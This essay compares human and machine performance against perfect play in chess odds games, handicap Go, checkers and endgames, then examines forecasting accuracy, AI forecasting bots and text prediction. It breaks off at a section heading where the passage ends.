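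### Chess without a rook

On 29 November 2025, players at a club in Jerusalem faced versions of Leela Chess Zero trained to play with pieces missing. Leela is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it played without its queenside rook. The games tested a long-held assumption among chess players that a master with an extra rook would beat anyone in a serious game.

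The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money. Leela took a few seconds a move and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, well above most club players but far below grandmasters, who are usually rated 2500 or more. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2321 would be expected to get the same score against these opponents in normal chess. In Leela's 17 games against titled players, the strongest of them an International Master rated 2463, its performance rating was 2417.

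With only 31 games, this figure is accurate to within about 100 points. It may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 people who received rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength. Leela also tends to accept an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take these draws, while stronger ones play on and risk losing.

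The players seldom lost through obvious blunders. The website Lichess gives players an accuracy score based on how closely their moves match a strong program's choices. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something, then won as the opponent made further small errors. The five people who beat it simplified into winning endgames.

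With less time, even the best players in the world do badly. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players, played three matches against Leela in 2025. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds bots on home computers and tunes their settings, reported the results in a forum post, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Nakamura drew a match of bullet chess, the fastest kind, in which Leela had no queen. He lost a blitz match 14 to 2 when Leela had no knight, and another 9.5 to 4.5 when it had no rook. In the rook match, he had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, and he moved first in eight of the 14 games.

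Nakamura expected the rook handicap to help him more. By the Elo formula, it was worth about 200 rating points more to him than the knight handicap, although Leela had a faster graphics card in the rook match. He was not unusually weak at this kind of chess. Between February and December 2025, Leela played 59 blitz games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, winning 39, drawing 11 and losing 9.

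In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more than half the points in a series of blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, winning 20 to 14 despite a losing record on his first day. The next best score was 25 to 32. Players often failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece up, and beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

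The table gives the human rating at which each handicap should produce an even score. The slow-game figures are Kaufman's estimates, and most of the blitz figures come from Leela's results. The unit of handicap size is the loss of the pawn in front of the king's bishop.

| Handicap | Size in pawns | Rating for an even score in slow games | Rating for an even score in blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 2600 | – |
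| Rook | 4 | 2400 | 2900 |
| Queen for a knight | 5 | – | 2600 |
| Two knights | Slightly more than queen for a knight | 2000 | – |
| Queen | 8 | – | Near International Master level |

The size of the queen-for-knight handicap is Kaufman's value for a queen minus his value for a knight. His value for a rook is surprisingly low, since beginners learn that a rook is worth five pawns and a knight three. Kaufman argues that those numbers describe endgames and matter little at the start, when a rook is stuck in the corner behind its own pawns.

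### Setting problems for people

The theory of perfect play doesn't help a player who starts a rook down. If the position is lost, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so all moves are equally good in theory. To choose between them, the player has to consider which mistakes this opponent is likely to make.

Exploitative play means choosing moves for their results against a fallible opponent, and it can differ from perfect play. Suppose a player in a lost position can either make a solid move, after which the opponent will go wrong 5% of the time, or set a trap with only one refutation, which the opponent will miss 30% of the time. Both moves lose against a perfect opponent, but against this one the trap works six times as often. In a level position, the same trap would be a mistake by the standard of perfect play, because the right reply would turn a draw into a loss.

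The odds bots learned exploitative play by training against Maia, a family of neural networks that predict human moves, according to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bots' online games. The commenter adds, with some uncertainty, that looking at more than about 1,000 positions used to make the program play worse. With more calculation, it found the answers to its own best traps and avoided setting them, even though a person would often have missed those answers. The developers later made the program allow for a weaker opponent when it calculates.

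Some of this skill would work against any fallible opponent, human or not. A poster on Kaufman's forum suggested that the bots choose the "trickiest" move over the strongest and would probably do worse against other programs. Kaufman partly disagreed. A player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since it is better to be outnumbered nine to eight than five to four. In Kaufman's tests, the odds bots also did far better than ordinary chess programs when giving a handicap to bots trained on human games. Kaufman thinks their advantage is probably smaller against traditional programs, but still clear.

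A perfect player with an extra rook would win every time, so anyone who fails to win with one against Leela has made real mistakes, however Leela induced them. But the handicap Leela can give depends partly on how well it steers people into positions where they make mistakes. A program that played even games perfectly but had no model of how people play might be unable to give a master a rook. The rook results therefore measure how much an opponent can gain by exploiting human play, which may be more than perfect play alone would gain.

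An opponent could probably exploit human mistakes more than Leela does. Leela learned from a model of how people play in general, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that it could make moderate gains by calculating more deeply and by studying a particular opponent's past games to predict their likely mistakes. According to the post, online statistics make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse as a result. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because the players had prize money at stake and used real boards, entering their moves only when ready.

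### A lower estimate

Alexander, who uses chess as one guide to how much forecasting could improve, estimates that the best human players now need a 2.4-pawn handicap to regain the advantage over computers. By Alexander's account, one pawn was enough when computers first overtook the world champion, and the figure has grown gradually since. Alexander treats 2.4 as a minimum and rounds it up to three because programs may still be improving.

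This is well below the four or five pawns that Leela can give grandmasters in blitz, but the two figures need not conflict, because Kaufman finds that people play Leela about 600 points better in slow games than in blitz. In his estimates for slow games, an extra pawn of handicap lowers the rating a player needs for an even score by 200 points, so 600 points is worth three pawns. Extrapolating from 2600 at three pawns gives about 2720 at 2.4 pawns, which is roughly the level of the world's top 50. This calculation is rough because it relies on only two estimates, but it suggests that 2.4 pawns is about right for elite players with plenty of time.

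A handicap figure based on ordinary programs, which are built for even games, would understate what a specialised odds bot can do. At an earlier event run by the organiser of the Jerusalem one, the program Komodo gave its opponents only a knight.

Estimates of how good perfect play would be are much less reliable. Alexander repeats two claims from the AI model Fable: that perfect play would be three to five pawns better than human grandmasters, and that no program could ever match a grandmaster while playing without its queen. Alexander could not follow the model's explanation. The second claim also needs to specify a time limit, since Nakamura only drew his bullet match with an extra queen.

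### Two stones at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The handicap is the number of stones the weaker player has on the board when play begins. Because the game ends with a score, a player who starts behind can still use it to measure progress, which a chess player in a lost position cannot do.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap in three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Yangcheng Evening News' *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (2026) puts the value of the stones at about 17 points. By comparison, the player who moves second in an even game gets only six or seven points in compensation. Guancha's *Given Two Stones, World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026) gives Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning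 at the start of the third game.

Shin also had much more time. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090s, powerful gaming graphics cards from 2020, according to DoNews' *Shin Jin-seo Beats KataGo With Two Stones* (2026), but that article is machine-written, so the hardware is less certain than the time limits. Efimenko's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers chose the handicap stones and the time advantage to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

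Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (Lee Bok-jin, 2026, *Ten Years After Lee Se-dol*). Two days later he won the second by 4.5 points, in a game that lasted almost five hours. *Shin Jin-seo Overcomes AI With Two Stones* (Cheon Byung-hyuk, 2026) calls this the first official win by a professional against KataGo. On 21 July Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points in 221 moves.

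Shin won by keeping the games simple. In the second game he chose the "flying knife", a long set sequence that uses up a large part of the board and leaves less room for a stronger opponent to catch up. He also avoided fights, because KataGo calculates them so well. If it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, it almost certainly has a good reply ready. Even so, Shin said after the second game that at one point he had thought he would lose. In the third, calmer game, he attacked on move 80, turned the stones he gained in the centre into territory, and kept recounting the score until the end.

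The margins give a rough estimate of how much worse Shin played than KataGo. If he started both games 18.5 points ahead, he lost about 14 points of that lead in the second game and 7 in the third. He lost an average of about a tenth of a point per move he made in the second game and less in the third. The true gap in skill could be larger or smaller, because a player with a comfortable lead may give up points for safety, and KataGo is designed mainly to win, not to narrow the margin.

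Three games is also a very small sample. A player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would still win at least two of them 16% of the time. According to Guancha, KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at two stones, and before the match people in the Go world thought even one win would be a good result for Shin. But Edaily's *I Played My Own Go Instead of Imitating AI* (2026) quotes Shin as wanting to try a harder challenge next time.

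The time limits may have mattered a great deal. Lee Se-dol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Can't stop AI in Go*) that after retiring he lost to AI even with two stones. He narrowly won a later game in which the program had 20 seconds a move and he had no time limit. KataGo learned mostly by playing itself in games that started roughly even, and had much less practice than Leela's odds bots at finding moves that people answer badly. A version trained to find such moves might be able to give more stones.

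Before programs were strong, Go players said that a master would need a handicap of about three stones to play against God on equal terms. Shin's result is compatible with this. He needed no more than about two stones against a program that was imperfect and short of time, and a perfect player might be able to give him a third. The match gives no reason to think that the best players are six or seven stones from perfect, but it can't rule that out, because nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect.

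### Programs also make mistakes

KataGo can lose badly to much weaker players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Playing without a handicap, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Its main strategy is to let KataGo's stones form a ring around some of its own, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

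The attacking program plays so badly otherwise that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. Ratings cannot describe all three results correctly, because they give each player a single number. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three ways of protecting Go programs, including extra training on positions from such attacks. Newly trained attackers could still beat each protected program. Reports of Shin's wins describe quiet play for territory, with no sign of the ring trick, so his result is better evidence of ordinary playing strength than Pelrine's.

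Programs also make mistakes without being deliberately attacked. Late in a game of Go, the board often splits into regions that no longer affect one another. In the 1990s the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe worked out how to calculate perfect play across certain kinds of region. Berlekamp used the method to construct endgames so finely balanced that he could beat top professionals at them by one point, although he was a far weaker player. Researchers at the University of Alberta have compared KataGo's play with exact solutions of small endgames and found that it, too, made mistakes in some of them.

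A point lost in an endgame is tiny compared with a two-stone handicap. The ring trick can make KataGo lose a whole game, but it depends on a kind of position that ordinary players rarely create. Neither result shows how many points KataGo loses over a normal game, but both show that it plays imperfectly, so a handicap against KataGo is not the same as a handicap against perfect play.

### Counting mistakes against perfect play

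For chess positions with only a few pieces left, computers have compiled tables showing the result of every possible move. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used these tables to find human mistakes in a very large number of online and grandmaster games. They looked at positions with at most six pieces, counting kings and pawns, and defined a blunder as a move that worsens the result under perfect play, such as turning a win into a draw.

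"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" found that the position predicted blunders better than the player's rating or remaining time did. The share of available moves that are blunders, a measure of the position's difficulty, was especially informative. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The study looked at endgames, while Leela's odds games begin with nearly all the pieces on the board, but the finding helps explain why steering people into difficult positions works so well even against masters.

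Checkers, also called draughts, allows a similar count over whole games. In 2007, after calculations that began in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so anyone who loses a game has made at least one mistake.

Marion Tinsley, the best checkers player of the twentieth century, lost fewer than ten serious games in more than 40 years. In 1992 he played 39 games for the world title against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team had built. He won four, lost two and drew 33. One of his wins came because the program stopped working. He therefore made at least two losing mistakes, or about one every 500 moves if he made 25 moves a game. He may have made others that Chinook didn't exploit. If a perfect program had also won two of the 39 games and drawn the rest, it would have scored about 53%.

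## Forecasting world events

Nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster would predict elections, wars or inflation, whereas researchers have proved what perfect play achieves in checkers. The best possible accuracy depends on how predictable these events are from the information available today. Researchers can still measure how accurate forecasters are and whether better methods keep improving their accuracy.

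### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer,

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting the month scores 0.04 if it lasts and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

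Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, the ceasefire has a chance *q* of lasting. A forecaster who gives it a probability *p* will score, on average,

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² is avoidable error, which disappears when the forecaster's probability *p* equals the true probability *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is irreducible uncertainty. If *q* is 80%, the best possible average score is 0.16, and a forecaster who claims to be certain that the ceasefire will last averages 0.20.

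Researchers can measure only the total, because nobody knows *q* for a real ceasefire. A score of 0.16 could come from a perfect forecaster with hard questions or a poor one with easy questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. Comparing forecasters' skill therefore requires giving them the same questions.

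### Bias, noise and missing information

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Ville Satopää and colleagues split forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high, or too low, across many questions. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to what happens. The third part is a lack of information, which leaves a forecaster unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

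The table shows how each affects the Brier score in an invented set of questions. With the best available information, half of the events have an 80% chance of happening and half have a 20% chance.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the likely events | Forecasts for the unlikely events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Biased | 90% | 30% | 0.17 |
| Noisy | 60% or 100%, at random | 0% or 40%, at random | 0.20 |
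| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Satopää and colleagues applied their model to forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues had used these tournaments to identify "superforecasters", the small share of participants with the best records. Superforecasters used information better than other participants, but their main advantage was less noisy forecasts. Training people in probability and putting them in teams also improved forecasts largely by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to reduce bias.

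Averaging forecasts is therefore an easy way to remove much of an individual forecaster's shortfall. If a hundred noisy forecasters err independently, their average will be close to the ideal forecast. Averaging doesn't remove a bias they share or supply information that none of them has, so anyone who wants to beat a large crowd needs to be less biased or better informed.

### Small gains over simple models

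A prediction market combines a crowd's forecasts by letting people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared such markets with polls and very simple statistical models, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

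Their football model was

chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) ÷ 2

The model uses each team's win rate over its last 16 games and the fact that home teams win 58% of games. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors have won eight, the model gives the home team about a 70% chance. It doesn't use injuries, weather or any other information about the game.

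The Las Vegas betting market's predictions of the final difference in points had a typical error of 13.3 points, only 3% smaller than the model's 13.7. A forecast based only on home advantage had a typical error of 14.5. In baseball, the market and the equivalent model had the same error to two decimal places. For films, the market's error was 6% smaller than that of a model that used only the number of screens and the number of web searches for the title. Goel and colleagues measured film takings on a logarithmic scale, so these errors mean the market was typically wrong by a factor of 1.9 and the model by a factor of 2.

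The researchers also tested whether the football market had missed something obvious by adjusting its predictions for which teams were playing and whether the home team was the favourite. The adjusted predictions were no more accurate. Reeves has since used the study to argue that AI forecasters may level off close to human performance, because most of the remaining error is irreducible.

The football results look different on another scale. Goel and colleagues report two other quantities for each method. Calibration error measures how far its probabilities are from how often the events happen, and discrimination measures how well it separates likely wins from unlikely ones. These are related to the Brier score by

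Brier score = uncertainty without knowing the teams − discrimination² + calibration error²

The uncertainty without knowing the teams is 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.244. The market's discrimination was 0.17 and the model's was 0.14, and both had a calibration error of 0.02. The market therefore removed about 12% of the uncertainty and the model 8%. Measured this way, the market's lead looks much larger than 3%. The study can't show how much of the roughly 88% that the market left a better forecaster could remove, because it compares two existing methods only with each other.

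### Weather and chaos

Scientists can use physics to estimate how good weather forecasts can get. Because weather is chaotic, detailed forecasts lose their value after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate. They suspect this is because computing power has grown exponentially, but the difficulty of forecasting also grows exponentially with the number of days ahead.

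In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the error in the starting measurements to a tenth would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its forecasts fitted what had happened, and the forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. This method can't produce real forecasts, because it requires knowing the later weather, and some of the adjustments probably compensated for faults in the model. But the result suggests that better knowledge of the starting conditions could extend forecasts by more than five days.

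Politics and economics have no equivalent calculation. Forecasters in these fields rely heavily on base rates, such as how often governments lose votes of confidence. Heninger and Johnson describe a kind of chaos in which long-run statistics change unpredictably. If history behaves like that, base rates will sometimes fail without warning. For other questions, the best possible forecast may be very accurate. Alexander suggests that someone who thoroughly understood AI and economics might be able to say almost with certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050.

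### Alexander's reply

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans and a 30% chance that they will level off near them. He argues, among other things, that sport is a misleading test because leagues work to keep most games close, and therefore hard to predict, by capping salaries and giving weaker teams first choice of new players.

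Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In the 37% of football games in which a winning team played a losing one, they found that the market's error was 13.2 points and the model's was 13.5. The objection also doesn't apply to films, since nobody tries to make a film's takings hard to guess. Alexander replies that the film model already used the most important fact, whether a film was opening on three screens or thousands. A forecast that gave every film the same takings was typically wrong by a factor of nearly seven.

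He also points out that adding the market to the football model cut the error by 0.4, half the 0.8 reduction from adding the teams' records. He calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard. The comparison still holds, and it shows that the market's gain was small only relative to the total error, which nobody has reduced much.

His strongest argument compares forecasts of sports with forecasts of world events. In the sports data, markets improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, a forecasting website where most questions are about politics, economics and technology, professional forecasters improved on the same guess by 0.13. People have therefore removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

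This shows that Metaculus questions are more predictable than football, but not that people have more room to improve on them. Some are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and anyone can beat a 50% guess on those. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) also reports that about 70% of Metaculus questions end in "no". Someone who knew only that and answered 30% every time would score 0.21, so about 0.04 of the professionals' 0.13 improvement over a 50% guess requires no knowledge of the events.

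### Three estimates of the ceiling

Alexander then estimates how good the best possible forecaster would be, using a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, Metaculus's professionals score 35 and perfect foresight scores about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He makes three comparisons and converts each result into the average probability that the best possible forecaster would give to events that later happen, when a market of very good human forecasters stands at 50%.

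| The best possible forecaster is ahead of the best humans by as much as... | Score | Average probability for events that happen | Forecasts that would give this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets are ahead of simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% |
| Samotsvety is ahead of ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% |
| Perfect chess is ahead of the best human players | 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% |

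The last column, which isn't Alexander's, shows that a lead of four percentage points is larger than it sounds. Suppose the market stands at 50% on each of 100 questions, and a forecaster correctly gives half of the events a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance. Of the 50 events that happen, 32 come from the first group and 18 from the second, so the forecaster gave them an average probability of 54%. That is only four points above the market's, but the forecaster disagreed with the market by 14 points on every question. A forecaster who correctly gave 67% and 33% instead would disagree by 17 points, and would lead the market by about as much as the football betting market leads someone who knows only which team is at home.

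The scores themselves are uncertain. Samotsvety's own published record gives the team a score of 50, which is 15 more than the professionals, and the estimate based on it adds another 15 to put the ceiling at 65. Alexander describes that record as something of an advertisement and says a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. The team's lead over the professionals would then be 5, and the same method would put the ceiling at 45, below the 50 that Samotsvety already claims.

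The chess estimate is even more sensitive. Alexander assumes that the best players are about three pawns short of perfect play, and treats this as three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. With a gap of 15 and a starting score of 50, the estimate would be 95. With a gap of 5 and a starting score of 40, it would be 55. Alexander's figure is 85, but he doesn't show how he reached it. Chess also has no irreducible uncertainty, so a player can keep improving until every move is right, whereas a forecaster can't improve on *q*.

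All three estimates use the size of one gap to guess the size of another, but the two may be unrelated. For instance, markets' lead over simple models depends on how simple the models are. Alexander acknowledges these weaknesses and says he relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. His figures are best read as examples of how much room for improvement might remain. The ceiling could still be barely above the best human teams, or well above 62%.

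### Professionals against bots

If world events are much more predictable than human forecasts suggest, machines should eventually forecast them better than people do. AI forecasting bots usually combine a general-purpose language model with a program that makes it search for news, work through the question in stages and merge several estimates. Alexander asked a bot from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Its forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A bot from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement suggests that the forecasts were based on similar evidence, but nobody can check their accuracy until 2040.

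Metaculus runs tournaments in which the ten best bots and ten professionals answer the same questions as teams. It scores the bots on each question by

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave the actual outcome a 66% chance and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score 9.5. The table shows the bots' average score per question.

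| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A deficit of 0.26 is tiny, like giving the right answer a 49.9% chance when the professionals gave it 50%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was far from statistically significant (P = 0.935). That P value implies a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the result is compatible with a clear lead for either side. The spring result was more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

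Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In the summer, professionals took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A bot team's score also depends greatly on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots answered on their own in the last hour and a half, when slightly more news was available. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

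Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that Preseen's bot came third in the spring Cup and that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of its top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but cautions that these results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

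By November, AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). He described two exceptions. The first is conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on these. The second is AI progress, which both people and AI have underestimated. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so within months. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so this doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

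### ForecastBench and the market price

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test, draws half its questions from statistics such as share prices and half from forecasting websites and prediction markets. The best system, made by Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. A statistical comparison of its overall accuracy with theirs gave P = 0.41, so it found no significant difference, though one could still exist.

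The human baseline is also old, because the superforecasters last took part in July 2024. They and the newest systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and did little updating, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers.

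Good Judgment also raises the possibility that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows participants a recent market price for each market question, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeats the price will look skilled because the market forecasts well. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system that relied heavily on market data only matched the market.

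*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, compares the accuracy of 527 ForecastBench entries with that of the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for testing so many at once. The two that came closest were Cassi's system, which beat the market by 0.022 Brier points, and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017 on 57 questions.

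On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. These models are much weaker than the leading systems, so the result doesn't show that Cassi's system copies the price.

If the superforecasters' lead over the market is real, it is also evidence against the lowest of Alexander's estimates. A forecaster who says 64% or 36% when the market says 50% beats it by 0.02 Brier points. The superforecasters' average lead was nearly as large, even though half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to beat the market. But the 95% interval for their lead is wide, from 0.002 to 0.035, and some of the markets may have been easier to beat than the one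 Alexander has in mind.

### Telling a plateau from further progress

If the bots level off just above the professionals, it could be because little is left to predict, which is the simplest explanation, or because the bots share the same limits. Many of them use the same few language models, read the same news and start from the same market prices. A bot that mostly follows the market will stay close to the market's forecasts even if better forecasts are possible.

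A plateau would be better evidence of a ceiling if bots with different models and sources all stopped at the same score, and if more computation, better data and averaging their forecasts no longer helped. Averaging improves accuracy only when the individual forecasts contain avoidable errors, and the best single bots still seem to make them. In the spring tournament, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though Wilson warns that differences between such small teams are noisy. De Neufville adds that bots still can't open some web pages that people can read, which should be easy to fix.

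If bots keep improving on the professionals' forecasts, that would show that the professionals had missed something they could have used. Each gain would raise the minimum estimate of how far human forecasts fall short of the best possible, but the full gap would remain unknown. The gains also wouldn't show that people reason badly, since bots may win by reading more. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic, and de Neufville says a bot can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

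The number of questions needed to detect a lead depends on its size and on how much the scores vary from question to question:

questions needed ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ average lead)²

The spring confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, Metaculus would need about 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of one point at the usual 0.05 significance level. That is equivalent to about 26 tournaments as large as the spring comparison, which had 99 questions.

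A larger lead is easier to detect, but a forecaster who is far ahead also disagrees with the others more, which makes the scores vary more. The table accounts for both effects. It compares the same three sets of forecasts as before with a market that stands at 50% on every question.

| Forecasts | Average lead over the market per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64% or 36% | 4 points | 380 |
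| 67% or 33% | 6 points | 250 |
| 75% or 25% | 13 points | 100 |

A real tournament would need more questions than this, because the answers to many are nearly certain in advance and because related questions, such as several settled by one election, add less information than independent ones.

Researchers have to compare tournaments to tell whether bots are still improving, and the score from each tournament is uncertain. If scores vary as much as they did in the spring tournament, detecting a four-point rise would take about 325 questions per tournament. The bots' one-point gain between spring and summer 2026 is therefore no evidence of either a plateau or further progress.

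De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so professionals and bots could both improve and still stay level with each other. Entering an unchanged bot in every tournament would give researchers a fixed standard for measuring both, as long as the bot could still find current news.

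## Predicting text and learning from little data

Someone who predicts the next word of a book can check it immediately by reading on, whereas a forecaster may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of next-word predictions in an afternoon. Language models easily beat people at this task, but they train on far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so people may be poor predictors of text and still be excellent learners.

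### Surprise per word

A predictor gives every possible next word a probability. Once the word is known, its surprise in bits is

surprise = log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ probability given to that word)

A word that a predictor gave a probability of 50% carries 1 bit of surprise, one given 25% carries 2 bits, and one given 6.25% carries 4 bits. If three words in a row had those probabilities, the average surprise would be about 2.3 bits per word. This average is the predictor's cross-entropy, which AI researchers usually call its loss (lower is better). A loss of 2.3 bits represents as much uncertainty as a choice among about five equally likely words, and that number of words is called the perplexity.

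In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a company adjusts the model on an enormous amount of text to make this loss as small as possible. Most companies measure loss per token and use natural logarithms, so each figure is 0.69 times what it would be in bits. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the "log-perplexity" OpenAI reports is the same quantity.

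### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people predict English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He used only the 26 letters and the space, which would carry 4.75 bits each if they were equally likely. A person read part of a passage and guessed the next character, then kept guessing until they got it. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times.

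Shannon recorded how many guesses a reader needed for each letter. These numbers contain all the information in the passage, because an identical twin who made the same guesses could use them to recover the text. But they don't show exactly how uncertain the reader was. If a reader's first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right the other 20%, the reader might be 80% sure of every letter, an uncertainty of 0.72 bits per letter. Or the reader might be certain of 60% of the letters and see two equally likely options for each of the rest, which averages 0.40 bits per letter.

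Shannon's upper and lower bounds extend these two cases to any number of guesses. When readers could see about 100 letters of earlier text, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter. The upper bound holds apart from sampling error, since a better predictor could only lower it. The lower bound strictly requires a perfect predictor, though Shannon argued from rough calculations that it held for people too. All the samples in this experiment came from one biography of Thomas Jefferson.

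In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, so the bets showed how sure people were as well as what they expected. Cover and King's estimate was also about 1.3 bits a character. Language models have since gone well below that. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used DeepMind's model Chinchilla to compress Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, or about 0.66 bits a character, not counting the size of the model. The comparison with people is rough, because the Wikipedia text included capitals, punctuation and formatting codes, and Chinchilla may have seen some of it in training.

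### People against small language models

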